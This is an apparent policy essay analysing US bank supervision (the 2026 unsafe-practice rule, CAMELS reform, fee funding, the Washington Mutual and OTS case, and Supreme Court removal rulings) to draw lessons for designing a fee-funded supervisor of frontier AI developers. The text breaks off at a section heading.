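Based on Tarullo's account, I don't find either side's usual remedy fully satisfactory, because controls on examiners also have drawbacks. Agencies try to make examiners consistent by giving them procedures to follow, but this can discourage the independent judgement that justifies having examiners at all. It can also leave banks with a lot of paperwork that does little to make them safer.

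### The 2026 rule on what examiners may criticise

On 27 August 2026, the OCC and the FDIC issued a rule, effective 2 November, that defines an unsafe or unsound practice for the first time. The practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation, and it must have materially harmed the bank's financial condition or be likely to do so if it continues. A material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund also counts. Horne's description covered possible harm, so requiring that harm be likely is a stricter test.

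The test for a matter requiring attention is less strict. Examiners may issue one if they could reasonably expect an imprudent practice to cause material financial harm under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions. They may also issue one for an actual breach of banking law, although the agencies plan to do so only for substantive breaches. Harm means damage to capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. Poor management, the sixth CAMELS component, counts only if it threatens one of the other five.

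Examiners can still mention other weaknesses in a "supervisory observation", but the bank doesn't have to act on it or show it to the board. Examiners can't turn an observation into a matter requiring attention just because the bank ignored it.

The finding in the invented example would probably survive, since the examiners had evidence that a foreseeable withdrawal could leave the bank $6 billion short. But they might have discovered the unchecked assumption nine months earlier, when the investment funds had only $12 billion on deposit. If the funds had withdrawn half of that, total withdrawals would have been $17 billion, including the $11 billion from other customers, and the bank would still have had $3 billion to spare. The examiners might then have been able to offer only an observation, which the bank could have ignored while the funds' deposits grew.

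Supporters say the rule will make examiners concentrate on risks that can cause a bank to fail. One told the agencies that a high share of findings concerned non-financial risks and that bank employees spent more and more time on examiners' demands. American Action Forum's *Bank Supervision Unsafe and Unsound Final Rule* expects less overreach and more consistency, but warns that little may change unless supervisors change their habits. FDIC chairman Travis Hill says the aim is to focus oversight rather than weaken it, according to Law360's *FDIC's Hill Says Supervision Rule Won't Tie Examiner Hands*.

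Critics fear that examiners who must wait until harm is likely may act too late to prevent it, and may miss disasters that are unlikely but would be very costly. Some critics regard weak procedures as an early warning of financial trouble, but the agencies say this does not match their experience. Others worry that banks will neglect their controls to improve their financial results.

The agencies answer that examiners could have used the new test at Silicon Valley Bank, because a large rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable throughout 2022. That is easier to say now than it was at the start of 2022. The OCC concedes that the narrower test could delay the discovery of risks and, in extreme cases, contribute to a bank's failure, though it thinks this is unlikely.

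The rule leaves the agencies plenty of discretion. They refused to set a percentage or time limit for "likely" or a figure for "material". They will apply a lower threshold of harm to larger and riskier banks. A cybersecurity weakness can still qualify if an attack would probably cause serious financial damage.

The agencies also left individuals out of the new definition. A manager at a huge bank could behave very badly without materially harming the bank, and might then repeat the conduct at a smaller one. Cases to remove individuals therefore continue under the older standards. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

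### The proposal to change CAMELS ratings

Examiners may still use the facts behind an observation when they rate a bank, so ratings could preserve some of the pressure that the rule removes. In May 2026 the joint council of bank agencies proposed changing the ratings too. It had studied scores from 2000 to 2025 and found that the management component influenced the overall score more than any other, especially in recent years.

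The proposal would end the "special consideration" for management. Examiners would generally give a management score of 3 or worse for weak risk management only if it created material financial risk, with exceptions for unreliable financial reports, failure to protect assets and serious breaches of law. They would need to find material financial risk or a visible decline in the bank's condition to give an overall score of 4 or worse because of weak risk management.

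Examiners would also stop scoring managers on how they respond to recommendations from auditors and supervisors. This could weaken informal requests in particular, because a bank would no longer risk a lower management score just for ignoring advice.

Bowman, who chairs the council, says the changes would make supervision more transparent and predictable. The council also argues that banks might lend more if examiners stopped downgrading them for minor procedural faults. Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026) summarises critics' comments. Some see the changes as an attempt to reduce scrutiny of banks, while others warn that financial damage shows up only after the bad decisions that caused it.

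The council acknowledges some evidence for the critics' view, citing 2025 research by Correia and colleagues that found the existing ratings gave more information about bank failure than balance sheets alone. It also accepts that managers might neglect controls that no longer affect their score, but expects the costs to be modest.

The comment period closed on 17 August 2026. Some commenters wanted the agencies to publish each bank's overall score after 90 or 180 days. That would let outsiders compare examiners' judgements with what later happened to the banks, although a bad score might frighten depositors even after the delay.

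## Paying for supervision with fees on industry

A poor CAMELS score also raises the fee that a national bank pays for its own supervision. Congress gives the OCC no money, and the agency gets about 94 per cent of its funding from fees that banks pay twice a year and most of the rest from interest on the government debt it holds. An AI supervisor could raise its money the same way, and the sums would be small. But one bank supervisor relied on a single bank for up to 15 per cent of its income and did almost nothing to restrain that bank.

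### How the fees work

The OCC's fee depends mainly on a bank's total assets. The OCC's *Office of the Comptroller of the Currency Fees and Assessments* (2025) sets the rates for 2026. For an invented national bank with $1 trillion in assets, the calculation for six months is:

- **First $250 billion of assets:** $7,031,393
- **Remaining $750 billion, at 0.0027447 per cent:** $20,585,250
- **Total:** $27,616,643

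If its assets don't change, the bank pays about $55.2 million for the year, or 5.5 cents per $1,000 of assets. A bank with $500 million in assets pays about $51,000, or 10.2 cents per $1,000, because the average rate falls as assets grow.

Banks with poor ratings pay a surcharge because they take up more of the examiners' time. The surcharge is 50 per cent of the ordinary fee for a bank with an overall CAMELS score of 3, and 100 per cent for a score of 4 or 5. The OCC calculates it only on the first $250 billion of assets, so a score of 4 would double the small bank's fee but raise the trillion-dollar bank's by about a quarter.

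The Federal Reserve traditionally covers its costs from interest on the securities it owns. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, it has also had to charge the largest banking groups, now generally those with at least $100 billion in assets, for the estimated cost of supervising them. It passes this money to the Treasury, so losing one of these groups would not directly reduce the Fed's budget.

The FDIC charges banks insurance premiums based on their size and risk. The premiums go into a fund that repays depositors when a bank fails and also covers the FDIC's running costs. Every insured bank owes premiums, whichever agency supervises it, so the FDIC, unlike the OCC, doesn't lose a bank's payments when the bank moves to a different supervisor.

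The European Central Bank (ECB) works out what supervision cost and divides the bill among banks. According to the ECB's *Total annual fees*, the total for 2025 was €690.0 million, of which the largest banks paid €659.1 million and smaller banks paid €30.9 million. The ECB's *How is the annual supervisory fee calculated?* explains that banks in each group share 10 per cent of their group's bill equally, with a discount for the smallest. Each bank's share of the rest depends on its total assets and its risk exposure, a measure that gives risky assets more weight than safe ones.

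The ECB's formula gives equal weight to total assets and risk exposure. Under it, a bank with €1 trillion in assets and a risk exposure of €300 billion would have paid roughly €24 million for 2025. With twice the risk exposure and all else equal, it would have paid about €35 million. A large bank that takes more risk therefore pays noticeably more under the ECB's formula, but under the OCC's it mostly doesn't until examiners lower its rating.

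### Making the companies that create the risk pay

Supporters of industry fees often invoke the principle that the polluter pays. Banks create the risks that make examiners necessary, so banks should pay for the examiners. The fees work well as a way to spare taxpayers the cost of supervision, but they don't cover the damage if a bank fails. They also give a bank little reason to be more careful unless they rise steeply with risk.

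Deposit insurance premiums are supposed to reflect a bank's risk, but that depends on someone measuring the risk correctly. Washington Mutual, a mortgage lender with $307 billion in assets, became the largest bank failure in US history in September 2008. At a hearing recorded in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), the FDIC's inspector general, Jon Rymer, said the bank's premiums did not rise because its main supervisor had rated it fundamentally sound from 2003 to 2007, even though the FDIC's own monitoring had found more risk. The FDIC charged the bank $216 million from 2003 to 2008, but legal limits and credits granted by Congress reduced its payments to $51 million. The FDIC estimated that the failure could have cost the insurance fund $41.5 billion, but the fund lost nothing because JPMorgan Chase bought the bank.

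The FDIC later changed its pricing to charge riskier banks more, as the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in 2011.

### Avoiding the yearly budget fight

Fees also let an agency plan for several years without asking Congress for money every year. If Congress set the budget, a bank that disliked its examiners could lobby to cut it. An agency that sets its own fees can hire quickly when risks grow.

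The OCC has used this freedom both to raise and to cut its rates. For 2025, under President Biden, the OCC (2024) raised its rates on assets above $40 billion by 16 per cent. In September 2025, under President Trump, the OCC (2025) cut those rates by 22 per cent and the rates on smaller amounts by 30 per cent. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) counted this as the fifth reduction since 2017. The agency will cut its rates by another 25 per cent in January 2027, which would lower the trillion-dollar bank's yearly bill to about $41.4 million. The rate on assets above $40 billion will then be about 32 per cent lower than in 2024.

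Newsroom America's *OCC Cuts Assessment Rates by 25 Percent for 2027* (2026) reports that the agency attributes the cut to greater efficiency and a surplus that had grown well beyond what its budget required. The OCC says it will still have ample resources. That may be true, but the cut shows how little fees protect an agency from its own leaders. The OCC could give up a quarter of its fee income without a vote in Congress, just as the Federal Reserve could shrink its supervision division without one. A president who controls the head of a fee-funded agency can therefore influence its budget without involving Congress.

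A legal challenge to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) tested whether an agency can be funded outside the yearly budget. Congress let the CFPB's director request the money the agency reasonably needed each year from the Federal Reserve, rather than charge banks for supervision. The amount was capped at 12 per cent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating costs, adjusted for inflation. Trade groups for payday lenders argued that this violated the Constitution, which allows the government to spend public money only when Congress has appropriated it. A federal appeals court agreed in 2022.

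The Supreme Court reversed that decision in May 2024 by seven votes to two. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that an appropriation is a law that authorises spending from a specified source of public money for stated purposes. Congress doesn't have to renew it every year. Thomas pointed out that early Congresses had let the customs service and the Post Office spend money they collected. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito warned that the ruling would let Congress create agencies whose spending it doesn't control.

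The decision makes a similar challenge to a fee-funded AI supervisor less likely to succeed, as long as a law specifies the source and purpose of the money. Congress could still change that law. In July 2025, it lowered the CFPB's funding ceiling from 12 to 6.5 per cent. The agency's leaders can also decline the money, and in February 2025 its acting director requested nothing for the next quarter.

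On 1 September 2026, two senior House Republicans, French Hill and Andy Barr, proposed going further by funding the CFPB through yearly appropriations and reducing several of its powers (Heltman, 2026, *House Republicans debut CFPB reform package*). Supporters of such plans want elected representatives to decide each year whether an agency deserves its money. Critics expect the companies it supervises to lobby for cuts. Both could be right, because a yearly vote lets Congress hold an agency to account but also gives the agency's opponents a regular chance to weaken it.

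### Paying examiners more

The bank agencies can pay more than most of the civil service. Congress allows them to set salaries outside the General Schedule, the pay scale for most federal office workers, which is capped at $197,200 in 2026. Fee funding does not automatically bring this freedom, which comes from separate laws. But fees make it easier to use, since higher salaries don't compete with other public spending.

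The OCC charges $137 an hour for special examinations in 2026, a rate meant to recover its costs. Over a working year of 2,080 hours, that comes to about $285,000, which is a rough estimate of what an examiner costs the agency. Much of this presumably goes to benefits, offices and support staff, so the examiner's salary is a good deal lower. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put median pay for US financial examiners, including those at private firms, at about $90,000 in May 2024.

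Better pay should help a supervisor recruit people who understand the business and keep them from leaving for the companies they examine. But Washington Mutual's supervisor had a bigger problem than a lack of skill. James Vanasek, the bank's chief risk officer from 2004 to 2005, told senators that the lead examiner had done an excellent job of finding and raising problems. Vanasek could not explain why the examiner's superiors had not been tougher.

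### Washington Mutual and the Office of Thrift Supervision

Those superiors ran the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a federal agency for savings institutions, or thrifts, which had to hold most of their assets in mortgage lending. Like the OCC, the OTS was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised. Washington Mutual, by far the largest of them, paid at least $30 million a year from 2003 to 2008, or 12 to 15 per cent of all OTS revenue, according to the 2011 report of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

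The OTS had enough staff at Washington Mutual to see what was wrong. Senator Tom Coburn put their work at the equivalent of 15 full-time employees a year. They recorded 545 problems between 2003 and 2008, including weak lending standards and poor control of risk, and 41 per cent were still unresolved when the bank failed. But the OTS took no enforcement action over the bank's soundness until 2008, when it took two informal, private ones. The agency's western regional director approved a version of the first action that the bank had written.

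In October 2006 the federal bank agencies told lenders to check that borrowers could still afford their mortgages after a low introductory rate ended. Washington Mutual calculated that this would reduce its sales of one especially risky type of loan by up to a third, and its chief risk officer advised waiting until the bank had to comply. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) let it wait. When the FDIC asked in April 2007 to check the bank's loan files, the OTS refused.

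The next month, OTS director John Reich emailed a colleague to cancel lunch so that he could eat with the bank's chief executive, and in the email he called the bank "my largest constituent". Reich later said this was a habit of speech from working in Congress. In July 2008 he sent the chief executive an apologetic email about a mild private agreement that the OTS wanted the bank to sign. The OTS took another two months to put the agreement in place, and the bank failed about three weeks later.

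The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded only that the OTS may have been lenient with Washington Mutual to protect its income, and that it may also have feared the bank would switch to another supervisor. The subcommittee's report gives other explanations as well. The OTS habitually deferred to managers, and examiners found it hard to criticise a profitable bank. The FDIC, whose income depended much less on Washington Mutual, did not challenge the bank's satisfactory rating before 2008 either, for much the same reason. Two of the bank's former risk officers had found the OCC stricter than the OTS, although both agencies relied on fees.

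Fees alone therefore don't explain the failure. The OTS was in a weaker position than the OCC because one bank supplied so much of its income and could leave.

Countrywide, one of the country's biggest mortgage lenders, showed how easily a bank could switch regulators. In March 2007 the OTS approved its banking subsidiary's application to give up its national charter and become a thrift (Inside Mortgage Finance, *OTS Approves Countrywide’s Thrift Charter Bid, Alignment of Regulatory, Business Objectives Complete*, 2007). The headline of an earlier Inside Mortgage Finance article said Countrywide had cited a friendlier OTS and less oversight. Countrywide spent its last 18 months under the OTS and was close to bankruptcy when Bank of America bought it in 2008. Neither the OCC nor the OTS had brought a public enforcement action against it.

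In its 2009 paper *Neglect and Inaction*, the Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer advocacy group, argued that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) had come to see banks as customers and avoided anything that might drive them away. Congress abolished the OTS in 2010, which removed one alternative, but banks can still choose between a national and a state charter. The OCC still competes for them, and says in its *Calendar Year 2027 Fees and Assessments Structure* that lower fees support its efforts to attract new entrants to the federal system.

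### What an AI supervisor might cost

As an illustration, suppose a supervisor oversees five frontier AI developers and assigns 20 examiners to each, roughly the size of the New York Fed's teams for its largest banks in 2014. The low estimate of the cost per examiner is the $285,000 derived from the OCC's hourly charge. The high estimate is $1 million, an assumption that allows for the very high salaries at AI companies.

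Each developer is assumed to have $10 billion in yearly revenue. This is a cautious figure for the largest companies, since OpenAI took in more than that in 2025.

| | At $285,000 per examiner | At $1 million per examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Total for 100 examiners | $28.5 million | $100 million |
| Equal share for each developer | $5.7 million | $20 million |
| Share of $10 billion in revenue | 0.057 per cent | 0.2 per cent |

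The higher estimate may still be too low, because the supervisor would also need secure offices and computing power to test models. But even if the total came to $300 million, each large developer would pay only 0.6 per cent of its revenue, which it could easily afford. A start-up with $100 million in revenue could not afford an equal share, which would take a fifth of its revenue even if the total were $100 million.

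The supervisor would probably find it harder to hire 100 suitable people than to pay them. It could offer bank examiners' salaries and struggle to recruit AI researchers, or match AI companies' pay and have to defend salaries far above those of other public officials.

### If one of the five developers leaves

If five developers paid equal fees, each would supply 20 per cent of the supervisor's income, a larger share than Washington Mutual supplied to the OTS. If fees were proportional to revenue and one developer earned half of the group's revenue, it would pay half the budget. An AI supervisor would therefore start out more dependent on a single company's fees than the OTS was.

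A developer might leave its supervisor by moving abroad, falling below the legal threshold for supervision or persuading Congress to put a different agency in charge. The law could make this harder by creating only one supervisor and covering any company that offers frontier models in the country, wherever it has its headquarters. AI developers would then be unable to switch supervisors as Countrywide did by changing its charter.

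The effect of a developer leaving also depends on the formula. Under a fixed rate like the OCC's, the supervisor would lose that developer's fee at once, though it could cover the gap from a reserve. If it divided its actual costs among the developers, as the ECB does with banks, the other four would have to make up the difference. At the lower cost in the table, each one's bill would rise from $5.7 million to about $7.1 million. The supervisor could avoid the increase by dismissing 20 examiners, but it would lose people who might be useful elsewhere.

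Another option is to send the fees to the Treasury, as the Federal Reserve does. The supervisor's budget would then not depend on keeping any one company under its supervision. The Federal Reserve can do this because it has other income, but an AI supervisor would probably need an appropriation from Congress, which could bring back the yearly budget fight. Congress could make those fights less frequent by setting the budget for several years at a time.

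None of these arrangements would remove the influence of a developer whose models the government uses or regards as vital to national security. Officials might hesitate to restrain such a company even if it paid no fee.

### Charging by computing power, revenue or risk

A fee based on computing power would most directly track a developer's technical activity, and it would cover models that a company uses only internally. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power, so a company could build a dangerous model and pay a modest fee. A charge on all computing would also fall on safety tests.

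Revenue is easier to check, because large companies already have audited accounts, and a fee based on it would not overburden a start-up. But the fee would not reflect some of the most serious risks. A developer that kept its strongest model for internal use might earn nothing from it directly, although the case for continuous supervision is strongest for internal use. The supervisor would also have to decide how much of Google's or Meta's revenue to count.

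Fees based on risk would come closest to making developers pay for the danger they create. But there is no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI developer is, and developers would have a reason not to report problems if they expected doing so to raise their fees. The supervisor might also seem to profit from harsh ratings. Ratings can also be too lenient, as when Washington Mutual's rating kept its deposit insurance premiums low while its risk grew.

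A mixture would avoid the worst of these problems. Each developer could pay a modest minimum fee, discounted for small companies, plus a share based on its AI revenue. The supervisor could also charge by the hour for unusually long investigations, as the OCC does for special examinations, at a rate that only covers its costs. Computing power would still be useful for deciding which companies to supervise, even if it weren't used to set their fees.

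## Who can dismiss the supervisor's head, and what protects its staff

A president who can dismiss the head of a supervisor can influence the agency's decisions, no matter how it raises its money. Under at-will removal, the president may dismiss an official for any reason or none. Under for-cause protection, the law allows dismissal only for stated reasons, often "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and a disagreement over policy does not count.

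For about ninety years, when Congress created an agency led by a commission, it could decide whether the president could dismiss the commissioners at will or only for cause. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended that choice for almost every agency that gives orders to private companies, though the Federal Reserve kept its protection against at-will dismissal. An AI supervisor with powers like a bank supervisor's would almost certainly have a head whom the president could dismiss at will.

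### How the leaders of the bank agencies hold office

The president nominates the leaders of all three federal bank supervisors and the Senate confirms them, but their terms and protection differ.

| Office | Term | Rule on dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Comptroller of the Currency, who heads the OCC | 5 years | The president may dismiss the Comptroller but must give the Senate reasons |
| Three appointed members of the FDIC's board | 6 years | The law does not mention dismissal |
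| Seven governors of the Federal Reserve | 14 years, staggered | Only "for cause" |

The Comptroller has no for-cause protection, because the law does not limit the reasons the president may give for a dismissal. The Comptroller and the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) hold two of the five seats on the FDIC's board. The president can dismiss both at will, so the White House needs only one more vote for a majority.

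A president has much less control over the Federal Reserve. One governor's term ends every two years, so a president who serves four years normally fills two of the seven seats, and can fill more if governors resign early.

### From *Humphrey's Executor* to *Collins v. Yellen*

The US Constitution gives "the executive Power" to the president but does not specify who may dismiss officials. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the president to get the Senate's consent before dismissing a postmaster. Chief Justice William Howard Taft reasoned that presidents cannot carry out the laws alone and must be able to remove people for whom they can no longer be responsible.

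Nine years later the Court allowed a large exception. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. Roosevelt wanted someone more sympathetic to his programme. He alleged none of the causes for dismissal listed in the law. Humphrey sued and died before the case ended. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the justices ruled unanimously for his estate. They described the commission's work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", meaning it resembled lawmaking and judging, and held that Congress could therefore protect the commissioners. Congress reaffirmed the Federal Reserve governors' protection the same year and later created dozens of agencies on the FTC's model.

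The Court began to narrow this exception in 2010. The CFPB had a single director rather than a commission, and in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) the Court held that Congress could not restrict the president's power to dismiss a sole director who used substantial executive power. It struck out the restriction but let the CFPB keep operating.

*Collins v. Yellen* (2021) applied the same rule to the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The Court held that the president's right to dismiss a sole director doesn't depend on how much power the agency has, rejecting the argument that this agency should be treated differently because it had less power than the CFPB. But the Court refused to cancel the agency's past decisions automatically. The shareholders who had sued would have to show that the unlawful protection had harmed them.

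The CFPB and the Federal Housing Finance Agency both supervise financial companies. After *Collins*, Congress could no longer expect to protect the sole director of an AI supervisor from being fired by the president without cause, although it might still have protected the members of a commission.

### The Federal Trade Commission and Federal Reserve rulings

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct and told them that keeping them in office was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

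Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an agency uses executive power whenever it enforces a law against private parties, so the president must be able to dismiss its leaders at will. He cited the FTC's powers to issue binding rules, decide cases itself and sue companies in court. He argued that the old "quasi" labels had only obscured what the agency did, and the Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

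On the same day, the Supreme Court reached the opposite result for the Federal Reserve in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). In August 2025 Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over an allegation that in 2021, before joining the board, she had claimed two homes as her principal residence to get better loan terms. William Pulte made the accusation. He is the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, a position that lost its for-cause protection in *Collins*.

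The Court voted five to four to let Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continues. Before the president made a final decision, the law entitled her to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for responding. A social media post telling her to resign did not meet that standard.

The Court has not decided whether the mortgage allegation, if true, would justify her dismissal, and Trump may try again with proper notice. Roberts wrote that "cause" at the Federal Reserve sets a "substantial threshold", and that judges should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. Otherwise, he warned, a president could use any past misstep as a pretext for removal, and governors would think about that risk when they voted.

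The government had not challenged the governors' protection itself, but the majority upheld it. Roberts relied on the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. Private shareholders chose most or all of their directors, and the president could not control them. Alexander Hamilton had argued for this independence because he feared that even a suspicion of political manipulation would destroy confidence in the bank.

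### Why the rulings conflict over bank oversight

The historical argument in *Cook* is about monetary policy, the central bank's control of interest rates and the money supply. But the governors also supervise banks, using the same kinds of power that made the FTC an executive body in *Slaughter*. They issue binding rules, fine banks and ban people from the industry.

Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in *Cook*, argued that the First and Second Banks were corporations with no government power over other banks, so they could not justify protecting officials who regulate an industry. Roberts replied that the early banks had acted as a watchdog over state banks, and that a central bank need not keep its original form. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, also dissenting, saw a "serious tension" between the rulings. She asked whether all the Federal Reserve's regulatory powers had the necessary connection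 to monetary policy and, if not, whether the Court was excusing the older ones because of their age.

Roberts partly answers her in a footnote to his opinion. The Court upheld the Federal Reserve "with its existing enforcement authorities" but did not suggest that Congress could add powers only loosely connected to monetary policy. So for now, the governors' protection also covers their bank supervision.

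The president can dismiss the Comptroller of the Currency over a policy disagreement but cannot dismiss the Federal Reserve's governors for that reason. At a company such as JPMorgan Chase, the Comptroller's agency supervises the main bank and the Federal Reserve supervises the parent company, though both agencies issue orders under the same section of the US Code. The difference in protection comes from the history of central banking and has little to do with the work of supervising a bank.

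Justice Elena Kagan had already questioned the exception in 2025, when the Court used similar reasoning in an emergency order about other agencies. She said the Federal Reserve's independence rests on the "same constitutional and analytic foundations" as that of those agencies (Axios, *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed officials*, 2025). Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority in both 2026 cases. Campbell expects the discrepancies to lead to challenges over bank oversight (*What comes next for the Fed's regulatory independence?*, 2026).

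Economists and lawyers also disagree about whether bank supervision should be independent. Skinner's *The Independence of Central Bank Supervision* (2024) quotes Agustín Carstens, then head of the Bank for International Settlements, as saying in 2023 that supervisors need "operational independence" to find weaknesses early and act forcefully. Skinner opposes extending a central bank's independence to its supervision because this shields supervisors from presidential control and lets them interpret the limits of their own job. The economist Andrew Levin told American Banker that executive agencies had traditionally led bank oversight, and that the Federal Reserve Act required the central bank to defer to the Treasury in a conflict over it. Kevin Warsh, a former Federal Reserve governor, argued in a speech that the central bank's independence was for monetary policy. DeLong disputes this in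 *Does the Federal Reserve Deserve Deference as a Bank Regulator?*

Separating bank supervision from central banking would be difficult. If a large bank runs short of cash, for example, its examiners' findings help the central bank decide whether to lend to it. The White House has still tried to separate them, through Executive Order 14215, which Tarullo (2025) dates to 18 February 2025. The order put the Federal Reserve's supervision and regulation under White House oversight but exempted monetary policy, as Notice & Comment explains. A governor can therefore be protected from dismissal and still face presidential instructions about banks.

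The governor in charge of supervision is also vulnerable as vice chair for supervision, a separate title with its own four-year term. *Cook* protects a governor's seat on the board but did not concern that title. Michael Barr gave up the title early, in February 2025, and stayed on as a governor, saying that a dispute over the position could distract the Federal Reserve.

### Whether Congress could protect the head of an AI supervisor

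Suppose Congress created a five-member AI commission that could inspect developers, order them to fix weaknesses and fine them. Those are executive powers under *Slaughter*, so the president could dismiss all five members at will, even if the statute protected them from dismissal. A court would probably strike out that protection and leave the commission in place, as happened to the CFPB. The president would then control the commission even if Congress had meant it to be independent. Justice Neil Gorsuch asked whether Congress would have given existing agencies so much power if it had known that the president would come to control them.

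Congress might try to use the Federal Reserve's exception by having the Fed supervise AI developers. The footnote in *Cook* makes this risky. AI could affect banks and prices, but an order about how a company monitors its models has little to do with setting interest rates.

A body that only gathered information might have a better chance of protecting its head from dismissal. Roberts left open the possibility of such protection for offices without executive power, and cited an earlier case that distinguished suing in court from work of "an investigative and informative nature" done to help Congress. Such a body could study AI developers and report its findings, but it could not order a developer to act on them. It might not even be able to compel a company to hand over its files, because elsewhere in the same opinion Roberts treated investigative powers as executive.

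The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the Supreme Court may look for founding-era precedents when it considers other exceptions to the president's removal power. AI supervision has no obvious precedent of that kind, as the Federal Reserve has in the First Bank of the United States.

Congress can still influence who leads the agency and how it votes. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists options including Senate confirmation, a quorum and a supermajority requirement. If the president's party held three of the commission's five seats and serious decisions needed four votes, at least one member from outside the party would have to agree.

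The effect of such a rule depends on which decisions need the extra vote. Suppose the president dismissed the two members from the other party. If the commission needed four votes to issue an order, the remaining three could not issue one, which would suit a president who wanted weak supervision. If it needed four votes to withdraw a finding, the remaining three could not withdraw one, though they could still neglect to enforce it.

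### What can protect the agency's staff and decisions

Career employees of the US government have more protection than the people who lead them. Once they complete a probationary period, their agency needs a work-related reason to dismiss them and must normally give them 30 days' notice and a chance to reply. They can appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. Under these rules, the head of an agency supervising AI developers could not lawfully dismiss an examiner just for writing an unwelcome finding.

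Recent changes have weakened this protection. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a new category for career staff who influence policy, who could be dismissed without the usual procedures and appeals. The government's personnel office estimated that it would cover about 50,000 posts. The category might include a senior official who decides which developers to examine, but not an examiner who tests a developer's records.

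The appeals board has lost much of its independence too. Trump dismissed one of its members, Cathy Harris, in 2025, and the Supreme Court let him keep her out of office during her lawsuit. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, included the board among the agencies likely to come under the president's control. An examiner might therefore have to appeal to board members whom the president could fire for ruling against the government.

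*Slaughter* also casts doubt on the legal basis of civil-service protection. An 1886 decision allowed Congress to protect lower-ranking officers from dismissal if a department head appoints them, and the Court did not overrule it. But Roberts quoted James Madison's "chain of dependence" running from the lowest officers to the president. Sotomayor pointed out that protecting subordinates breaks that chain just as protecting leaders does, and that the government had not denied this at the hearing. The Congressional Research Service says *Slaughter* may affect civil-service protection.

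Examiners who are protected from dismissal still depend on their superiors. The agency's head can overrule an examiner's finding, assign the examiner to a different company or abolish the post. Industry fees can spare the agency from having to seek funding from Congress each year, but the head still decides how to spend the money.

Fixed procedures make interference harder to hide. The law could require an examination of every developer each year, a written record of the examiners' conclusions and a signed decision from any superior who changes them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules of this kind. But these rules also slow the agency down, which may suit an official who doesn't want to act.

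The head could also be required to publish reasons for withdrawing a finding. In AI, as in banking, immediate publication might do damage, for instance by revealing a weakness that thieves could use to steal a model. The agency could publish a short explanation at once and the full record after the developer had fixed the weakness. Other developers could then see whether the agency treated all developers alike.

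In the meantime, the agency could send the full record to congressional committees in confidence. The committees could question the head, withhold money or refuse to confirm a successor. But a reporting duty has little effect if a president ignores it and Congress does not act. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside government agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. That September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

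Courts protect developers from harsh treatment much more strongly than they protect the public from leniency. A developer facing an order or a fine can demand evidence, challenge the agency's reasoning and ask a judge to suspend the order. A developer treated leniently has no reason to sue, and a member of the public usually cannot show the personal injury that courts require. In *Slaughter*, Roberts cited an earlier ruling that left it to the executive branch to decide how aggressively to pursue lawbreakers.

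### The case for a removable head

Supporters of a removable head argue that someone who can stop a company from using its most valuable product should answer to an elected politician. Roberts argued that voters should know whom to blame when an agency does badly, and they can't vote out a commissioner. He also argued that protecting officials from dismissal doesn't take politics out of an agency, because officials who don't fear the president may depend more on Congress.

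The argument has some force for AI, because experts disagree about how much danger is acceptable. A stricter supervisor might prevent a catastrophe or needlessly delay a medical discovery. Technical knowledge helps to estimate both risks but cannot settle how to weigh them. A president who can dismiss the head at will can also replace one who is too close to the industry. A head who can be removed only for cause might neglect the job for years without doing anything that counted as cause.

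Making the agency's head removable from the start would also give developers one less ground for challenging its orders. *Collins* makes it hard for companies to overturn past decisions on that ground, but a lawsuit can still delay an agency for years. Congress could also decide how much power to grant the agency knowing that the president would control it.

### The case against a removable head

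The main objection is that a president could use the agency to reward friends and punish enemies. Sotomayor warned that Congress had protected commissioners for this reason. Supervision is especially open to such abuse because much of it is discretionary and secret. An official could punish a disliked developer by asking for more documents, delaying a permission or describing a minor weakness as serious. Each decision might look reasonable to an outsider who could not see how the agency treated other companies.

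A head whom the president could dismiss at any time might avoid any decision likely to annoy the president, even without an order. Developers who knew this would have good reason to seek the president's favor. Roberts accepted this reasoning for the Federal Reserve when he worried about how fear of dismissal would affect governors' votes.

Sotomayor also disputed that elected officials can control an agency only if its members can be removed at will. The president already chose the FTC's chair, influenced its budget and could dismiss commissioners who neglected their duties. The agency's priorities changed noticeably from one president to the next, even while its members were protected from at-will removal.

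### If a president orders leniency for one developer

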